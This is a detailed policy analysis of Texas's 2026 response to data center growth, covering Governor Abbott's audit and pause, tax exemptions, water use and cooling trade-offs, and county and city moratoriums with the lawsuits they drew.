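In the June directive, Abbott pledged to work with the Legislature to "repeal sales tax exemptions" for data centers. *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026), his press release from the same day, used the milder phrase "phase out outdated tax incentives".

Martinez (2026) reported in *Greg Abbott recommends data center industry crack down* that the Data Center Coalition, a trade group for the major technology companies, generally welcomed Abbott's proposals but warned that no single approach would suit the whole industry. At a Senate hearing in July, the group's vice president of state policy, Dan Diorio, testified that fully repealing the tax exemption risked ending Texas's rise as a market for data centers. He said the exemption encourages companies to keep reinvesting in their sites. The industry also argues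 that jobs and local taxes make up for the lost revenue.

Reason Foundation's *Texas’ data center tax exemptions are good tax policy* defends the exemption without relying on the number of jobs. Economists generally dislike taxing what businesses buy to make their products, because the tax gets built into the price and customers may then pay sales tax on top of it. States often exempt manufacturers' equipment for this reason. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, wants Texas to keep this exemption and extend similar ones to more industries.

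This is a good argument for a general exemption but a weaker one for the present exemption, which excludes a company that buys the same servers for a 50,000-square-foot data center. The foundation is right to question the word "cost", because the state's figure assumes that companies would have spent the same money in Texas without the tax break. If some would have built in another state, Texas would not have collected tax on their purchases anyway. The foundation also says that supporters of repeal put the cost at more than $3 billion a year, roughly twice the comptroller's forecast.

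State senator Phil King, a Republican, told the July hearing that the exemption shifts the burden of paying for public services onto citizens. That is true of any data center that would have come to Texas without it, and each side tends to make whichever assumption suits it about whether they would have come. The exemption on electricity is probably the hardest part to defend as a way to attract data centers, because it continues long after a company has chosen its site.

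Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, voted for the exemption in 2013 but announced on November 10 that she had filed legislation to repeal it, according to KRIS 6 News' *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions* (2026). Repeal also has support in the House, where a senior member said at an August 19 hearing that he intended to carry a full repeal bill and expected it to pass, according to Warner and Thornton's *Data Center Industry Responds in Wake of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026). Their firm represents data center companies and set up a trade group for them, so it had little reason to exaggerate the threat of repeal.

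The Legislature's hardest choice may be whether to repeal the exemption for companies that already have it. If it repeals the exemption only for new projects, the state will keep losing revenue for up to 20 years on sites it has already certified. If it includes existing projects, it will raise taxes on owners who invested partly because the state promised them the exemption. After the July hearing, Warner and Thornton expected existing projects to be a target.

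### What technology companies promised Trump

Seven companies signed Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March 2026: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Under The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), they agreed to build, bring or buy new generation for their data centers and to pay its full cost. They also agreed to pay for every upgrade needed to deliver the power, including work on the wider network, and to keep paying whether or not they used the electricity. Where possible, they would make their backup generators available when the grid was short of power. Trump's proclamation went further, saying the companies "guarantee" that their energy needs will not raise household electricity costs.

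On paper this comes very close to what Abbott asked for.

| | Companies' pledge to Trump | Abbott's June directive | PUCT's July proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own connection | Companies pay | Data centers pay | Data centers pay in cash |
| Wider network upgrades | Companies pay | Data centers pay "all" infrastructure costs | Undecided |
| New generation | Companies build, bring or buy it | A law in 2027 | Not covered |
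| Household bills | No increase, and lower in the long term | Lower | Fairer shares of transmission costs |
| Sales tax exemption | Not covered | Repeal in 2027 | Not covered |

The companies promised Trump more on network upgrades and new power generation than Texas had yet proposed to require. Their pledge covers every large item on Abbott's list except taxes.

CEPR, a left-leaning think tank, called the pledge "a pinky swear" because it is unenforceable. In July the White House added 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives, 28 data center developers and the 23 Republican governors, according to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*. The Texas signers now include the utilities Oncor, AEP Texas and CenterPoint. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* page presents the wider range of signers as an answer to critics who doubted the pledge could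 be enforced, since it now covers those who set power prices as well as those who pay them.

The additional signatures do not make the pledge binding, but some of the signers have power over electricity bills. The governors pledged to carry out its principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". In Texas, the obvious way to do that is through the PUCT's cost rules. If the PUCT counts network upgrades as part of a data center's connection costs, Oncor and the other utilities will have to charge the companies for the upgrades they have already promised to pay for.

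## Water use and what the state does not know

The first condition Abbott listed on ABC concerned water. Regulators could not have checked in August whether data centers met it, because most companies had not told the state how much water they used. Abbott cited this gap as a reason for the audit, writing to the regulators that it "hinders your ability to make fully informed decisions".

### How a data center uses water

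Almost all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. COMPASS's *Water Use Requirements for Data Centers in Texas*, a white paper from a research group at the University of Texas at Austin, divides cooling into two stages. Air or liquid first carries the heat away from the chips, and a second system releases it outdoors. The second stage largely determines how much water a site uses.

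A cooling tower releases heat by evaporating water. The operator has to keep replacing the water that evaporates and drain some of what remains before it gets too salty. Dry cooling uses fans to blow outdoor air past hot pipes. A heat pump works like a refrigerator, using a compressor to move the heat outside.

When developers promise "closed-loop" cooling, they mean that the same liquid circulates past the servers repeatedly. The site can still consume water if the loop passes its heat to a cooling tower, where water evaporates. Google's recent commitment for its new data centers also covers how the loop releases its heat, since The Texas Tribune (2026) describes the systems as both closed-loop and air-cooled.

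Saving water usually takes more electricity. The table applies COMPASS's ranges to a data center whose servers draw a steady 100 MW all year.

| Cooling method | Water used on site in a year | Power drawn by the whole site | Relative cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower | 400–580 million gallons | 110–135 MW | 1 |
| Evaporating water into the air that cools the servers | 260–440 million gallons | 135–150 MW | 1 |
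| Heat pump combined with evaporation | 110–350 million gallons | 115–135 MW | 3 |
| Heat pump | 70–110 million gallons | 130–160 MW | 5 |
| Dry cooling | Under 10 million gallons | 160–190 MW | 0.5 |

At the midpoints of these ranges, switching from a cooling tower to dry cooling saves nearly 490 million gallons a year but raises power demand by about 52 MW, or 43 percent. The increase may be smaller at new AI sites that run liquid directly over the chips, because efficient cooling inside the building leaves less work for the equipment outside.

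Power plants also use water. COMPASS puts consumption at 0.2 to 1.1 gallons per kilowatt-hour for gas plants and almost nothing for wind and solar. If half of the extra electricity came from wind and solar and most of the rest from gas, the plants would use about 150 million gallons more, and the switch to dry cooling would still save more than two-thirds of the water. If it all came from the gas plants that use the most water, the switch would save no water overall, but it would still reduce demand on the water supply of the town next to the data center.

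Saving water can take more electricity, which is a problem for Abbott because he also wants data centers not to take power that the grid needs. In June he recommended that the Legislature require the most efficient water recirculation systems. Charles Perry, a Republican state senator from West Texas, went further at a September 1 hearing, promising that evaporative cooling "won't be allowed coming out of the next session", according to Inside Climate News' *There's No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*. Dry cooling works worst in hot weather, so a ban would probably add the most demand on summer afternoons, when the grid is already near its peak. Google said at the same hearing that it uses evaporative cooling at parts of two Texas campuses because it saves energy.

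Operators could also cool data centers by evaporating water that isn't part of the drinking supply. Oil wells in the Permian Basin bring up about 20 million barrels of salty water a day. COMPASS says a fifth of it is low enough in salt for reverse osmosis, the cheaper kind of desalination. That is about 60 billion gallons a year before treatment losses, but a data center would have to pay for extensive treatment, and for pipelines if it were not near the wells.

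### How much water the industry uses

COMPASS estimates that Texas data centers used 43.5 billion gallons of water in 2025, or about 0.75 percent of the state's projected demand of 5,861 billion gallons. It also cites a lower estimate of 25 billion gallons, or 0.4 percent. Irrigation accounts for more than half of the state's demand, and cities and towns for 29 percent.

Both estimates include water used at power plants, which the state already counts as a separate category of demand. Cooling the data centers uses much less water. COMPASS assumes 8 GW of data centers that run at 85 percent of capacity and use a quarter of a gallon for each kilowatt-hour their computers consume, which works out to about 13 billion gallons a year.

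Even that may be too high. A presentation hosted by the University of Houston gives an average of 95 gallons per megawatt-hour, less than a tenth of a gallon per kilowatt-hour, which would lower the total to about 5 billion gallons. The state's own survey suggests a similar total. Inside Climate News reported that 81 facilities disclosed their water intake, which came to nearly 1.3 billion gallons. If all 335 operating data centers in the Tribune's count averaged the same amount, they would take about 5.4 billion gallons, or 0.1 percent of the state's demand. This is only a rough check, because companies that answered may use less water than those that did not.

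The forecasts are much higher. COMPASS projects that data centers will account for 3 to 9 percent of the state's water use between 2030 and 2040, again including power plants. *Texas regulators will require data centers to report water usage this spring* (2026), from the groundwater trade association NGWA, cites an estimate of nearly 3 percent by 2030.

COMPASS's range depends on how many data centers developers build. Its lowest case has 40 GW of data centers in 2030, but Ascend Analytics expects total peak demand on the ERCOT grid to grow by only about 29 GW by then. COMPASS's 2030 figures are therefore more likely too high than too low, unless many data centers operate off the grid.

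The source of the electricity matters nearly as much. For the same amount of data center capacity in 2040, COMPASS finds that a grid running mostly on gas, coal and nuclear power could use over 180 billion more gallons of water a year than one running mostly on wind and solar. The difference is several times its estimate for the whole industry in 2025. Texas could save a lot of water through its choice of power plants, but the community impact review does not control that choice.

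### One dry town

A share of the state's water is a poor guide to local conditions, because Texas cannot easily move water from wet regions to dry ones. In April, 85 percent of the state was in drought, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Data Center Developers Play Offense on Water*. COMPASS compared data center locations with the state's projections for 2040 and found several large projects in parts of West and Central Texas where the state expects shortages.

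Crowell, a North Texas town of 600 people, was already short of water when a developer approached its supplier, the Red River Authority. The Texas Tribune reported that residents had to cut their daily use by 40 percent and could not run sprinklers or wash their cars. GEAA (2026), a group that campaigns to protect the Edwards Aquifer, told lawmakers that an average midsized data center could use as much water as 1,000 homes, and a large one as much as 15,000.

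GEAA's figure for a large site, about 1.6 billion gallons a year, seems far above normal for Texas. It is more than the 81 facilities in the state's survey reported using combined. On average, each of those facilities used roughly as much water as 150 homes. Even that much added demand would be a serious burden on a town of Crowell's size during a drought.

In May, almost three months before Abbott's pause, the Red River Authority turned the developer down because the authority did not have enough water. A supplier can protect a town this way when a project needs the supplier's water. That protection is weaker if the developer can drill its own wells, or if a supplier with falling reserves wants the revenue.

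### The survey that Abbott cited

Lawmakers used the 2026–27 state budget to order the PUCT to study water and power use at data centers and cryptocurrency mines. Working with the Water Development Board, the PUCT opened a survey on April 2 and asked operators how much water and electricity they used, where the water came from, how they cooled their servers, and whether they relied on the grid or their own power plants.

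The Texas Tribune reported that the PUCT had notified 377 companies and that 28 of them, about 7 percent, had replied. Abbott and his spokesman probably relied on this figure when they claimed that fewer than 10 percent of data centers had responded. But those 28 companies answered for 92 facilities. A later Tribune article describes the 377 as facilities rather than companies, which would make the response rate 24 percent.

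The figure was also out of date. The PUCT reopened the survey for ten days in July and ended with 155 respondents, which Inside Climate News treats as individual facilities. If the 377 were also facilities, 41 percent had responded before Abbott ordered the audit. Abbott was still right that the state knew too little. About a quarter of the 155 were not data centers, and only 57 gave enough information for the PUCT to compare cooling methods. The commission found that evaporative systems used nearly four times as much water per megawatt-hour, but its analyst described the result as directional rather than definitive.

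The Water Development Board's annual survey gave Abbott better evidence, because state law requires companies to answer it, while they could legally ignore the PUCT's questions. In 2025 the board sent it to 341 data centers, up from 22 in 2023. Only 17 percent had responded by June 2026, and only 30 percent by August 26.

The maximum fine for not responding is $500, and local prosecutors have to bring the case. State law also bars companies that do not respond from getting some environmental permits, which could matter far more to them than the fine. On September 14 Abbott told the board to penalize companies that had not reported, saying they "appear to have committed civil and criminal violations" (News Radio 1200 WOAI, *Governor Abbott Directs TWDB To Penalize Data Center Reporting Failures*, 2026). A month later the attorney general's office sent warning letters to 156 data centers (Rains,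 *156 Texas data centers warned to comply with water use reporting requirements*, 2026). But officials did not know whether anyone had ever charged a data center (Martinez and Ford, *Texas’ crackdown on data centers exposes limits of state law*, 2026).

### Why companies did not answer

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told lawmakers in June that companies in a competitive industry have to protect confidential information. He later said that a company's methods of cooling and saving electricity give it an advantage over rivals. He suggested that the agencies combine the answers and remove the companies' names.

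Protection from competitors is a plausible reason for keeping a cooling design secret, but a weak one for withholding a site's total water use. Google publishes that figure every year for each of its data centers and remains competitive. Senator Perry said that a company that had a problem disclosing its water use needed a different business model, "because you’re asking for a public resource".

The state may be partly to blame. Officials told senators that they had no complete contact list for operators, so they could not tell whether a company had ignored the survey or never received it. Hunt (2026) reports in *Texas asked data centers to report their water use* that Mary González, a Democratic state representative from El Paso County, had already questioned how the PUCT recruited respondents. But two companies also declined to appear at the June hearing, and the Republican who had invited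 them said they "didn’t want to face tough questions".

### Whether the silence justified a pause

The PUCT's survey covered operating and planned sites, and about two-thirds of the final respondents were already operating. The audit covers only projects that have not yet switched on, so it cannot show how much water existing data centers use, which is the gap the Water Development Board's survey exposed. The pause also puts no pressure on the owners of existing data centers unless they have a new project waiting.

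The audit is more useful for planning. The KERA News interview *Texas lawmakers are still trying to figure out how much water* (2026) describes a state water plan with no projections for data centers. According to a research report quoted by EnergyCapitalHTX, sites that opened in 2025 will not enter the plan until 2032. In the meantime, the Water Development Board intends to make projections using the locations and amounts of power in data centers' requests to connect to the grid. Those requests include hundreds of gigawatts for projects that will never be built, so without an audit the board could badly overestimate future water use.

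That is a good reason to question developers, but it does not show that Texas had to stop every large data center from connecting while it waited for answers. ERCOT could have refused to connect each project only until its own developer replied. Developers would have had the same reason to respond, and those that replied promptly would not have had to wait for the others. State senators discussed a similar idea for existing sites, requiring data centers to answer a survey before they could get a water connection.

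### Noise, exhaust and public access to the answers

People who live near proposed sites also worry about constant noise, bright lights and pollution from gas plants and backup generators, The Texas Tribune reported. Solving other problems can make these worse. Dry cooling saves water but needs large, noisy fans. Running backup generators during a power shortage helps the grid but releases exhaust nearby.

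How much noise a neighbor would notice depends on the equipment, the distance and any walls in between, so it is not much help to say that data centers in general are loud or quiet. ERCOT wants to publish each project's noise levels, water use and electricity demand, but it has asked developers for permission first. *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details* (Foxhall, 2026) reported on December 3 that developers had agreed for only six of more than 400 projects. Regulators may therefore learn a good deal from the audit that a site's neighbors cannot see. Competition is an especially poor reason to withhold noise levels, because anyone with a sound meter can measure them from the fence once a data center is running.

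## Who may refuse a data center in Texas

Whether a Texas community can refuse a data center depends mostly on whether the site is inside a city. Neighbors who learn how loud a planned data center will be, or how much water it will use, may find that nobody nearby has the power to refuse it. Trump said that some communities want data centers and that others are making a mistake, an argument that assumes communities can choose.

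### On either side of the city limit

Texas cities with more than 5,000 people can adopt a home-rule charter, which lets them govern themselves as long as they do not contradict state law. Ma (2026), in *San Marcos becomes the first Texas city to ban data centers*, counts 352 cities with these powers. They can zone land, which means deciding what kinds of buildings may go where. Trey Wilson, a land-use lawyer, told the San Marcos Daily Record that cities can also use their control of local utilities. But he said that no local government can reject a project just because it is controversial, since the developer could sue over its property rights.

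Counties have only the powers that the state constitution or the Legislature gives them. A few can zone particular places, such as Padre Island, and counties can regulate how owners divide up land. Most cannot refuse a building because of what it is for.

About 120 of the planned data centers, nearly half, would be on unincorporated land, where only a county governs. Experts told The Texas Tribune (2026) that developers increasingly choose these areas because building there is easier. The landowner and the company buying the land then largely decide whether a data center is built. Hill County Judge Shane Brassell, who heads the county's governing body, knew of at least eight projects only because people had told him which farmers had sold their land.

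A county can refuse to give a data center a tax break. In March, commissioners in Brazoria County, on the Gulf Coast, voted down a property tax abatement for a 620 MW data center and its gas plant (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The county judge, Matt Sebesta, told angry residents that the county could do almost nothing else. The developer could still build if it paid the full tax.

Counties can also grant the tax break and attach conditions, such as limits on noise. Kayla Landeros, who teaches land law at Baylor University, suggested this approach to Ma for counties that have little other authority. In exchange for this influence, a county gives up some of the revenue that Trump cited as the reason to accept a data center.

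A community's vote for a project can be weak evidence that it wants a data center. In July 2025, commissioners in Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, voted 3–1 to support "Project Patriot", which their agenda described as a large investment with 60 well-paid jobs. The county judge also wanted them to signal that they would waive its property taxes. Nobody at the meeting called the project a data center, and an economic development official from the city of Granbury had signed a nondisclosure agreement and could not answer the commissioners' questions. Trump could have cited the vote as a sign that Hood County wanted a data center.

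### Hood County

By June, developers had proposed eight data centers on more than 7,600 acres in Hood County, which has 62,000 people. Three of them, all from one developer, could together use up to 3 GW. Commissioners had little information for judging the proposals, because six of the seven plans the county received included no estimate of power use and two included none of water use. Abbott later tried to fill these gaps with his audit, but developers had to respond to ERCOT instead of the county.

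Hood County had an unusual legal argument for refusing data centers. A 1999 state law lets it regulate development on unincorporated land to protect the watershed of Lake Granbury and the Brazos River. In February Commissioner Dave Eagle, a lawyer, proposed a six-month pause on industrial projects. The draft order (Hood County, 2026) based the pause on that law and would have stopped the county from accepting applications or issuing site permits.

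On February 10, shortly before the vote, the county attorney read out a letter from two Republican lawmakers, state senator Paul Bettencourt of Houston and state representative Jared Patterson of Frisco. They had asked Attorney General Ken Paxton to "investigate" counties that tried to impose a moratorium and "explore any necessary legal actions", according to Texas Scorecard. The commissioners rejected the pause 3–2.

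The letter probably mattered, but it may not have decided the result. Two of the three who voted no, the county judge and Commissioner Kevin Andrews, had already argued that the county lacked authority and could not afford the lawsuits, so the letter swayed at most the third. Shelby Slawson, a Republican state representative, replied that the legal opinion Bettencourt and Patterson cited did not fit Hood County, according to Texas Scorecard.

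A second attempt failed by the same margin on February 24. The commissioners instead decided to ask Paxton whether they had the authority, according to KERA News' *Hood County rejects second data center moratorium, seeks attorney general's opinion* (2026). Delta County, in northeast Texas, asked seven questions about moratoriums on data centers and on solar, wind and battery projects. The Texas Secretary of State published both requests, with briefs due in late March. As of December 5, neither request had a known answer.

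The closest guidance on county moratoriums dates from 2023, when Franklin County wanted to halt solar farms using a power to enforce health laws. The attorney general's office replied that a moratorium would create a new law instead of enforcing an existing one. But the reply did not cover counties' other regulatory powers, as a legal analysis on Mondaq pointed out. Hood County's watershed law provides one such power.

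After failing to pass a pause, the commissioners tightened their ordinary rules. In March they voted unanimously to require more detail about water, energy and drainage, and to let buildings and parking lots cover only 10 percent of a site instead of 50 percent. Matt Long, who helped write the rules, admitted that the aim was to make them so strict that no more data centers would come, an admission that could hurt the county in court.

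The commissioners also revoked their approval of an 862-acre project called Fort Spunky after a local water board refused to supply it. The developer sued, saying that the county had no power to reject the project over water. The developers of two other projects also sued, arguing that their plans counted as approved because the county had missed its deadlines.

In July, a judge dismissed the suit over the two delayed projects, which let the county continue its review (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*). The developers appealed. Texas Policy Research's *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit* describes the ruling as mostly about procedure, so the ruling does little to help counties that lack Hood's special law.

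### Hill County

Hill County, about 55 miles south of Fort Worth, has no such law, but its commissioners went further on May 12 by approving a one-year pause that also covered power generation and energy storage. The county attorney had warned them that passing it risked a lawsuit. Robert Paterson, a professor of land use planning at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the county was on "good grounds" because the pause had an end date and gave officials time to study risks to public health. He also said that Texas had no good test case.

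Hill County dropped its data center moratorium and adopted new review requirements after the developer RCM Hill sued in federal court over a planned 1,235 MW campus near Hillsboro. The company had spent more than 16 months and almost $1 million on the project and had contracts to buy over 800 acres for more than $80 million, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026).

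According to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026), RCM Hill argued that the county had no power to impose a moratorium and that the pause had taken the company's property without compensation. K&L Gates, which lobbies for data centers, thought the first argument was probably the stronger one in Texas.

The second argument would have been difficult to win because the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. RCM Hill would therefore probably have had to show that a one-year delay did unusual damage to its investment. The $100 million figure was also a hundred times what RCM Hill said it had spent.

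Hill County never tested this. It has about 35,000 people, so losing the full $100 million would have cost more than $2,800 per resident. Twenty-three days after the first vote, on June 4, the commissioners unanimously rescinded the pause and adopted a checklist for developers instead. The company dropped its suit, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward the company's legal fees, according to KXXV. Brassell told The Texas Tribune (2026) that he still considered the moratorium a success and thought the checklist was on firmer legal ground.

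The suit ended without a ruling on whether a Texas county may impose a moratorium. Tom Green County, in West Texas, dropped its plans for one because of the suit, according to MultiState. Austin County, west of Houston, still passed a moratorium in July.

A developer with a weak case can therefore still win if the county cannot afford the damages it would owe if it lost. This makes places less free to choose than Trump suggests. Hill County's elected commissioners made the choice that Trump called a mistake, then reversed it because they feared the damages, even though their worries about water and noise were unresolved.

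### San Marcos and other cities

On June 16, the city council of San Marcos, between Austin and San Antonio, voted 4–3 to define data centers in the zoning code and allow them nowhere in the city. This is a zoning ban, though people often call it a moratorium. Council member Lorenzo Gonzalez, who had first opposed the ban, came to support it, saying that the benefits remained speculative and many of the residents' concerns were unresolved.

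Bettencourt promised a challenge on two grounds. One is House Bill 2559, a 2025 law that he said limits development moratoriums to 180 days. Land-use experts told Ma the law does not apply because San Marcos changed its zoning. The other is a 2023 law, nicknamed the Death Star, which stops cities from passing rules that conflict with state law. The 2023 law is the more serious threat because it is unclear which local rules it forbids. Paterson thought courts could uphold the ban if it fits the city's long-term plan.

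The ban had little immediate effect, because nobody was proposing a data center inside the city. In February the council had turned down a developer that wanted San Marcos to annex a 200-acre site expected to use over 25 million gallons of water a year. At least two other projects are just outside the city, in unincorporated Hays County, where the ban does not apply. Hays County commissioners could only pass a resolution asking for a pause. If both projects draw on the same aquifers as San Marcos, the ban will not protect the city's water from them.

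Athens also banned data centers in August, by a 3–2 vote, according to CRE Daily's *Texas Data Center Moratoriums Spread as Backlash Grows*. The city is the seat of the East Texas county where a developer withdrew in July. San Antonio discussed a pause of 90 to 180 days. State law requires a city to complete a process of about three months before such a pause can begin, according to the City of San Antonio's *City Council Discusses Moratorium on Data Center Construction* (2026).

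Other local governments prefer measures less likely to provoke a lawsuit. MultiState found at least 100 local measures on data centers since July 2025.

| Place | What it did | Can it stop a project? |
|---|---|---|
| Lockhart | Limited data centers to heavy-industry zones in two parts of the city | Yes, elsewhere in the city |
| El Paso | Requires a permit from the city council and 300 feet between data centers and homes | Yes, one project at a time |
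| Forney | Requires a permit and 1,000 feet between data centers and homes | Yes, one project at a time |
| Kerrville | Restricts locations and makes developers disclose cooling and water use | Yes, if it is in the wrong place or the city lacks the water |
| Alvin | Passed a resolution against data centers | No, because the city has no zoning |

El Paso's method best fits Abbott's promise of local approval because elected officials decide on each project after seeing the plans. It would also suit Trump, since a council that wants a data center can approve it, but most counties have no similar method.

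### Texas officials who want slower growth

Helen Kerwin, a Republican state representative from Glen Rose, next to Hood County, asked Abbott for an "IMMEDIATE PAUSE" in March, almost five months before he ordered one. She wanted time to study water supplies and the grid. Amazon already had a tax deal for a 600 MW data center in her district, and she knew of at least five other potential applications. In April she said that she wanted to pause the industry but not stop it, and that the word "regulation" scared her. She suggested a "guideline" that would limit developers to closed-loop cooling.

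Three days after posting her letter, Kerwin went to the White House with nearly 100 other Texas Republican legislators. Trump officials told them the administration wanted more data centers in Texas. The Center Square's *Texas Republicans at odds with Trump AI expansion goals into rural areas* quotes Shelley Luther, a state representative, on the meeting. She said afterward that she and others had called data centers essential to the country's future but objected to their taking rural water and power and to the noise, lights and loss of property value. Wes Virdell, who represents part of the Hill Country, warned about high-voltage lines crossing the region and left feeling that the concerns "fell on deaf ears".

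Agriculture Commissioner Sid Miller, also a Republican, objected that Abbott's August directive was too weak. Miller called it "all hat and no cattle" and wanted a special session to pass laws "with teeth", The Texas Tribune reported. The consumer group Public Citizen also asked for a special session, along with an immediate moratorium and more authority for counties. In its testimony to a House committee on August 19, the group also called for stronger public participation in air permits (Public Citizen, 2026).

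Abbott's position on who should decide has shifted. His June plan did not expand local control (The Texas Tribune, 2026). In Bullard on June 30 he said, "We must prohibit them from building AI data centers in rural Texas neighborhoods." Goldenstein and Guo (2026) wrote in *Gov. Greg Abbott calls for ban on data center development* that this appeared to go further than his June plan. Abbott spoke only of rural neighborhoods, though some headlines described a ban across rural Texas. He had not defined "neighborhood," and if the term includes three ranch houses on a county road, the ban would cover a lot of Texas.

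A ban of this kind, unlike local control, would stop a data center that a rural neighborhood wanted, so it conflicts with Trump's argument more directly than the pause does. By August, Abbott was telling ABC that developers must get local approval, which would let that neighborhood approve the data center.

### Officials who resist

Bettencourt makes the most developed case against local vetoes. He told the Tribune that Texas needs "statewide, top-down guidelines", because nothing would get built if 254 counties and 1,000 cities all made their own rules. He also attended the White House meeting and found the administration persuasive. He thinks that opponents are shortsighted and that growth brings jobs and higher wages.

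His argument is mainly against local rules, so it leaves room for a statewide audit like Abbott's. It works well for the grid, since a data center in one county can affect the power supply in another, but less well for noise and traffic, which mostly affect people nearby. Texas cities have also had different zoning rules for decades without stopping construction.

Wayne Christian, a Republican member of the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, welcomed Abbott's June directive but opposed "government overreach or fear-driven bans". Will Metcalf, a Republican state representative from Conroe, told an industry executive at a March hearing that a technology park there would be a good site. Metcalf is the kind of local politician Trump had in mind, and letting each community decide would suit Conroe as well as it suited Kerwin's district.

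Texas Policy Research, a group that favors limited government, argues that neighbors can already sue under nuisance law when a data center seriously interferes with the use of their land, and that lawmakers should show this is not enough before creating new powers. That is a reasonable requirement, but nuisance suits protect neighbors poorly. They are expensive and usually come after the building is running, when moving it is no longer realistic. They also do little for a neighbor whose well runs dry, because Texas law generally lets landowners pump the water under their land without compensating the people next door.

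### The legal force of a governor's letter

Abbott's August directive had a much larger effect than any county's vote, but its legal basis is weaker than it appears. In the letter, Abbott tells the PUCT and ERCOT that they "must conduct" the audit because some data centers failed to answer the PUCT's survey (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). That failure does not by itself give him the power to order an audit.

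The Texas Supreme Court considered a similar letter in 2022. Abbott had told the Department of Family and Protective Services to investigate parents of transgender children over certain medical treatments. The court found that the letter cited no legal authority for binding the agency. It noted that governors often appoint agency heads but that state law rarely gives governors formal control over their decisions. The governor may try to influence an agency within the law, but the agency "alone bears legal responsibility for its decisions", the court wrote in a passage quoted by Texas Metro News.

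The same reasoning probably applies to the PUCT, whose commissioners the governor also appoints. Some executive orders, such as those a governor issues after declaring a disaster, have the force of law, but Abbott sent a letter instead of issuing an order.

The regulators went along with the delay. ERCOT has to follow its own rules, including the August 7 deadline for classifying projects, unless the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) grants an exception for good cause. The PUCT's *Order Granting Good Cause Exceptions*, from a separate case in 2025, shows how this works. The PUCT granted ERCOT's exceptions on August 20, and its authority to do so gave the delay to Batch Zero a firmer basis.

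Stopping finished data centers from switching on is harder to defend. The three exceptions, as the law firm Pillsbury describes them, concern the classification deadline, the stability assessments and the timing of notices about technical models, not switching on a data center. The 17 projects that had completed every other step would therefore have the best case against the pause, since they could ask which rule let ERCOT hold them back.

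Suing would still be difficult. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that ERCOT shares the state's immunity from lawsuits and that complaints about its conduct belong with the PUCT, which had approved the audit. A developer would also be suing the organizations that decide when it gets power, and the delay might end before the case did. The industry's main trade group responded to the directive by asking regulators to finish quickly.

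Companies sometimes gave way to Abbott before any regulator had acted. The developer Diode withdrew from Henderson County in July after concluding that its project did not meet his directives or the community's expectations, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott’s Standards* (2026). The June directive placed no duty on Diode. But Abbott appoints the regulators and can sign or veto bills, which gives him influence that a county judge lacks, and a company planning to stay in Texas for 20 years has reason to avoid a quarrel with him.

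### What the regulators can require

On August 19, state regulators told the House Committee on State Affairs that they have no explicit authority over the community impacts that Abbott's audit covers. Warner and Thornton report that the agencies would rely on developers to answer voluntarily.

This limits what Abbott can do for rural neighborhoods. The Batch Zero rules allow ERCOT to disqualify a developer that lied about ordering its equipment. But if ERCOT refused a connection because the cooling fans would be too loud, the developer could argue that no law lets a grid operator set noise limits.

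The law is less clear when a developer refuses to answer the PUCT's questions. ERCOT might argue that it can hold back the project until it has the answers, but it would be enforcing questions on subjects neither body regulates. Most developers answered by November, which suggests that few wanted to test this.

The concession also weakens Abbott's claim that developers must first get local approval. The audit can record a county's objection, but the county has no power to refuse a data center, and the regulators have no explicit power to refuse one on its behalf. In September, probably nobody could have turned down a data center in Hood County for being too close to a house, except perhaps the county itself under its disputed watershed powers.

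Gleeson, the PUCT's chair, said the audit's results would undoubtedly shape legislation in 2027 and urged developers to give complete answers. His view of the audit as preparation for new laws is a more realistic account of the community questions than Abbott's talk of denying connections.

### What Washington could do

Trump would have trouble overriding the pause. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees interstate power lines and wholesale electricity markets in most of the country, but Texas kept its grid separate, so the commission has no general authority over ERCOT's market and cannot simply order ERCOT to resume connecting data centers.

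Federal reliability standards still apply in Texas, and the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary connections and deliveries of power in an emergency. During the 2021 storm, the Department of Energy used this authority at ERCOT's request to let power plants exceed their pollution limits. Using it to connect a data center would be odd, because a new customer makes a shortage worse. But the Trump administration has interpreted the authority broadly, and in 2025 used it to keep a Michigan coal plant open past its planned retirement. The administration could try to use it for a data center in Texas, but the order would face a strong challenge in court.

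Trump's executive order against state AI laws created a Justice Department task force to sue states over those laws and sought to restrict federal funding for states that keep them. The Center Square lists data center infrastructure and permitting among the order's exceptions. A pause on grid connections seems to fall under that exception, so Trump would have to change his policy to use it against Texas.

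Congress has more authority here than the president. It can regulate interstate commerce, and that probably covers a law about a national industry's electricity supply. But some members disagree with Trump. Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a nationwide halt to data center development, and that legislators in at least 14 states were considering moratoriums.

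That leaves persuasion, which Trump had already tried at the White House in March. It worked on Bettencourt and failed on Virdell and Luther.

### Bills for the 2027 session

The Legislature can settle most of these questions when it meets in January. Cody Vasut, a Republican state representative whose district includes part of Brazoria County, introduced a bill in 2025 to let counties regulate large developments that affect health, safety or noise. The bill never reached the House floor, and he has promised a similar one for 2027. Rep. David Cook, a Mansfield Republican who ran for the state Senate, promised a bill to give counties "reasonable authority" over data centers and has said that counties should be able to pass moratoriums. He also agrees with Trump that data centers are critical to national security.

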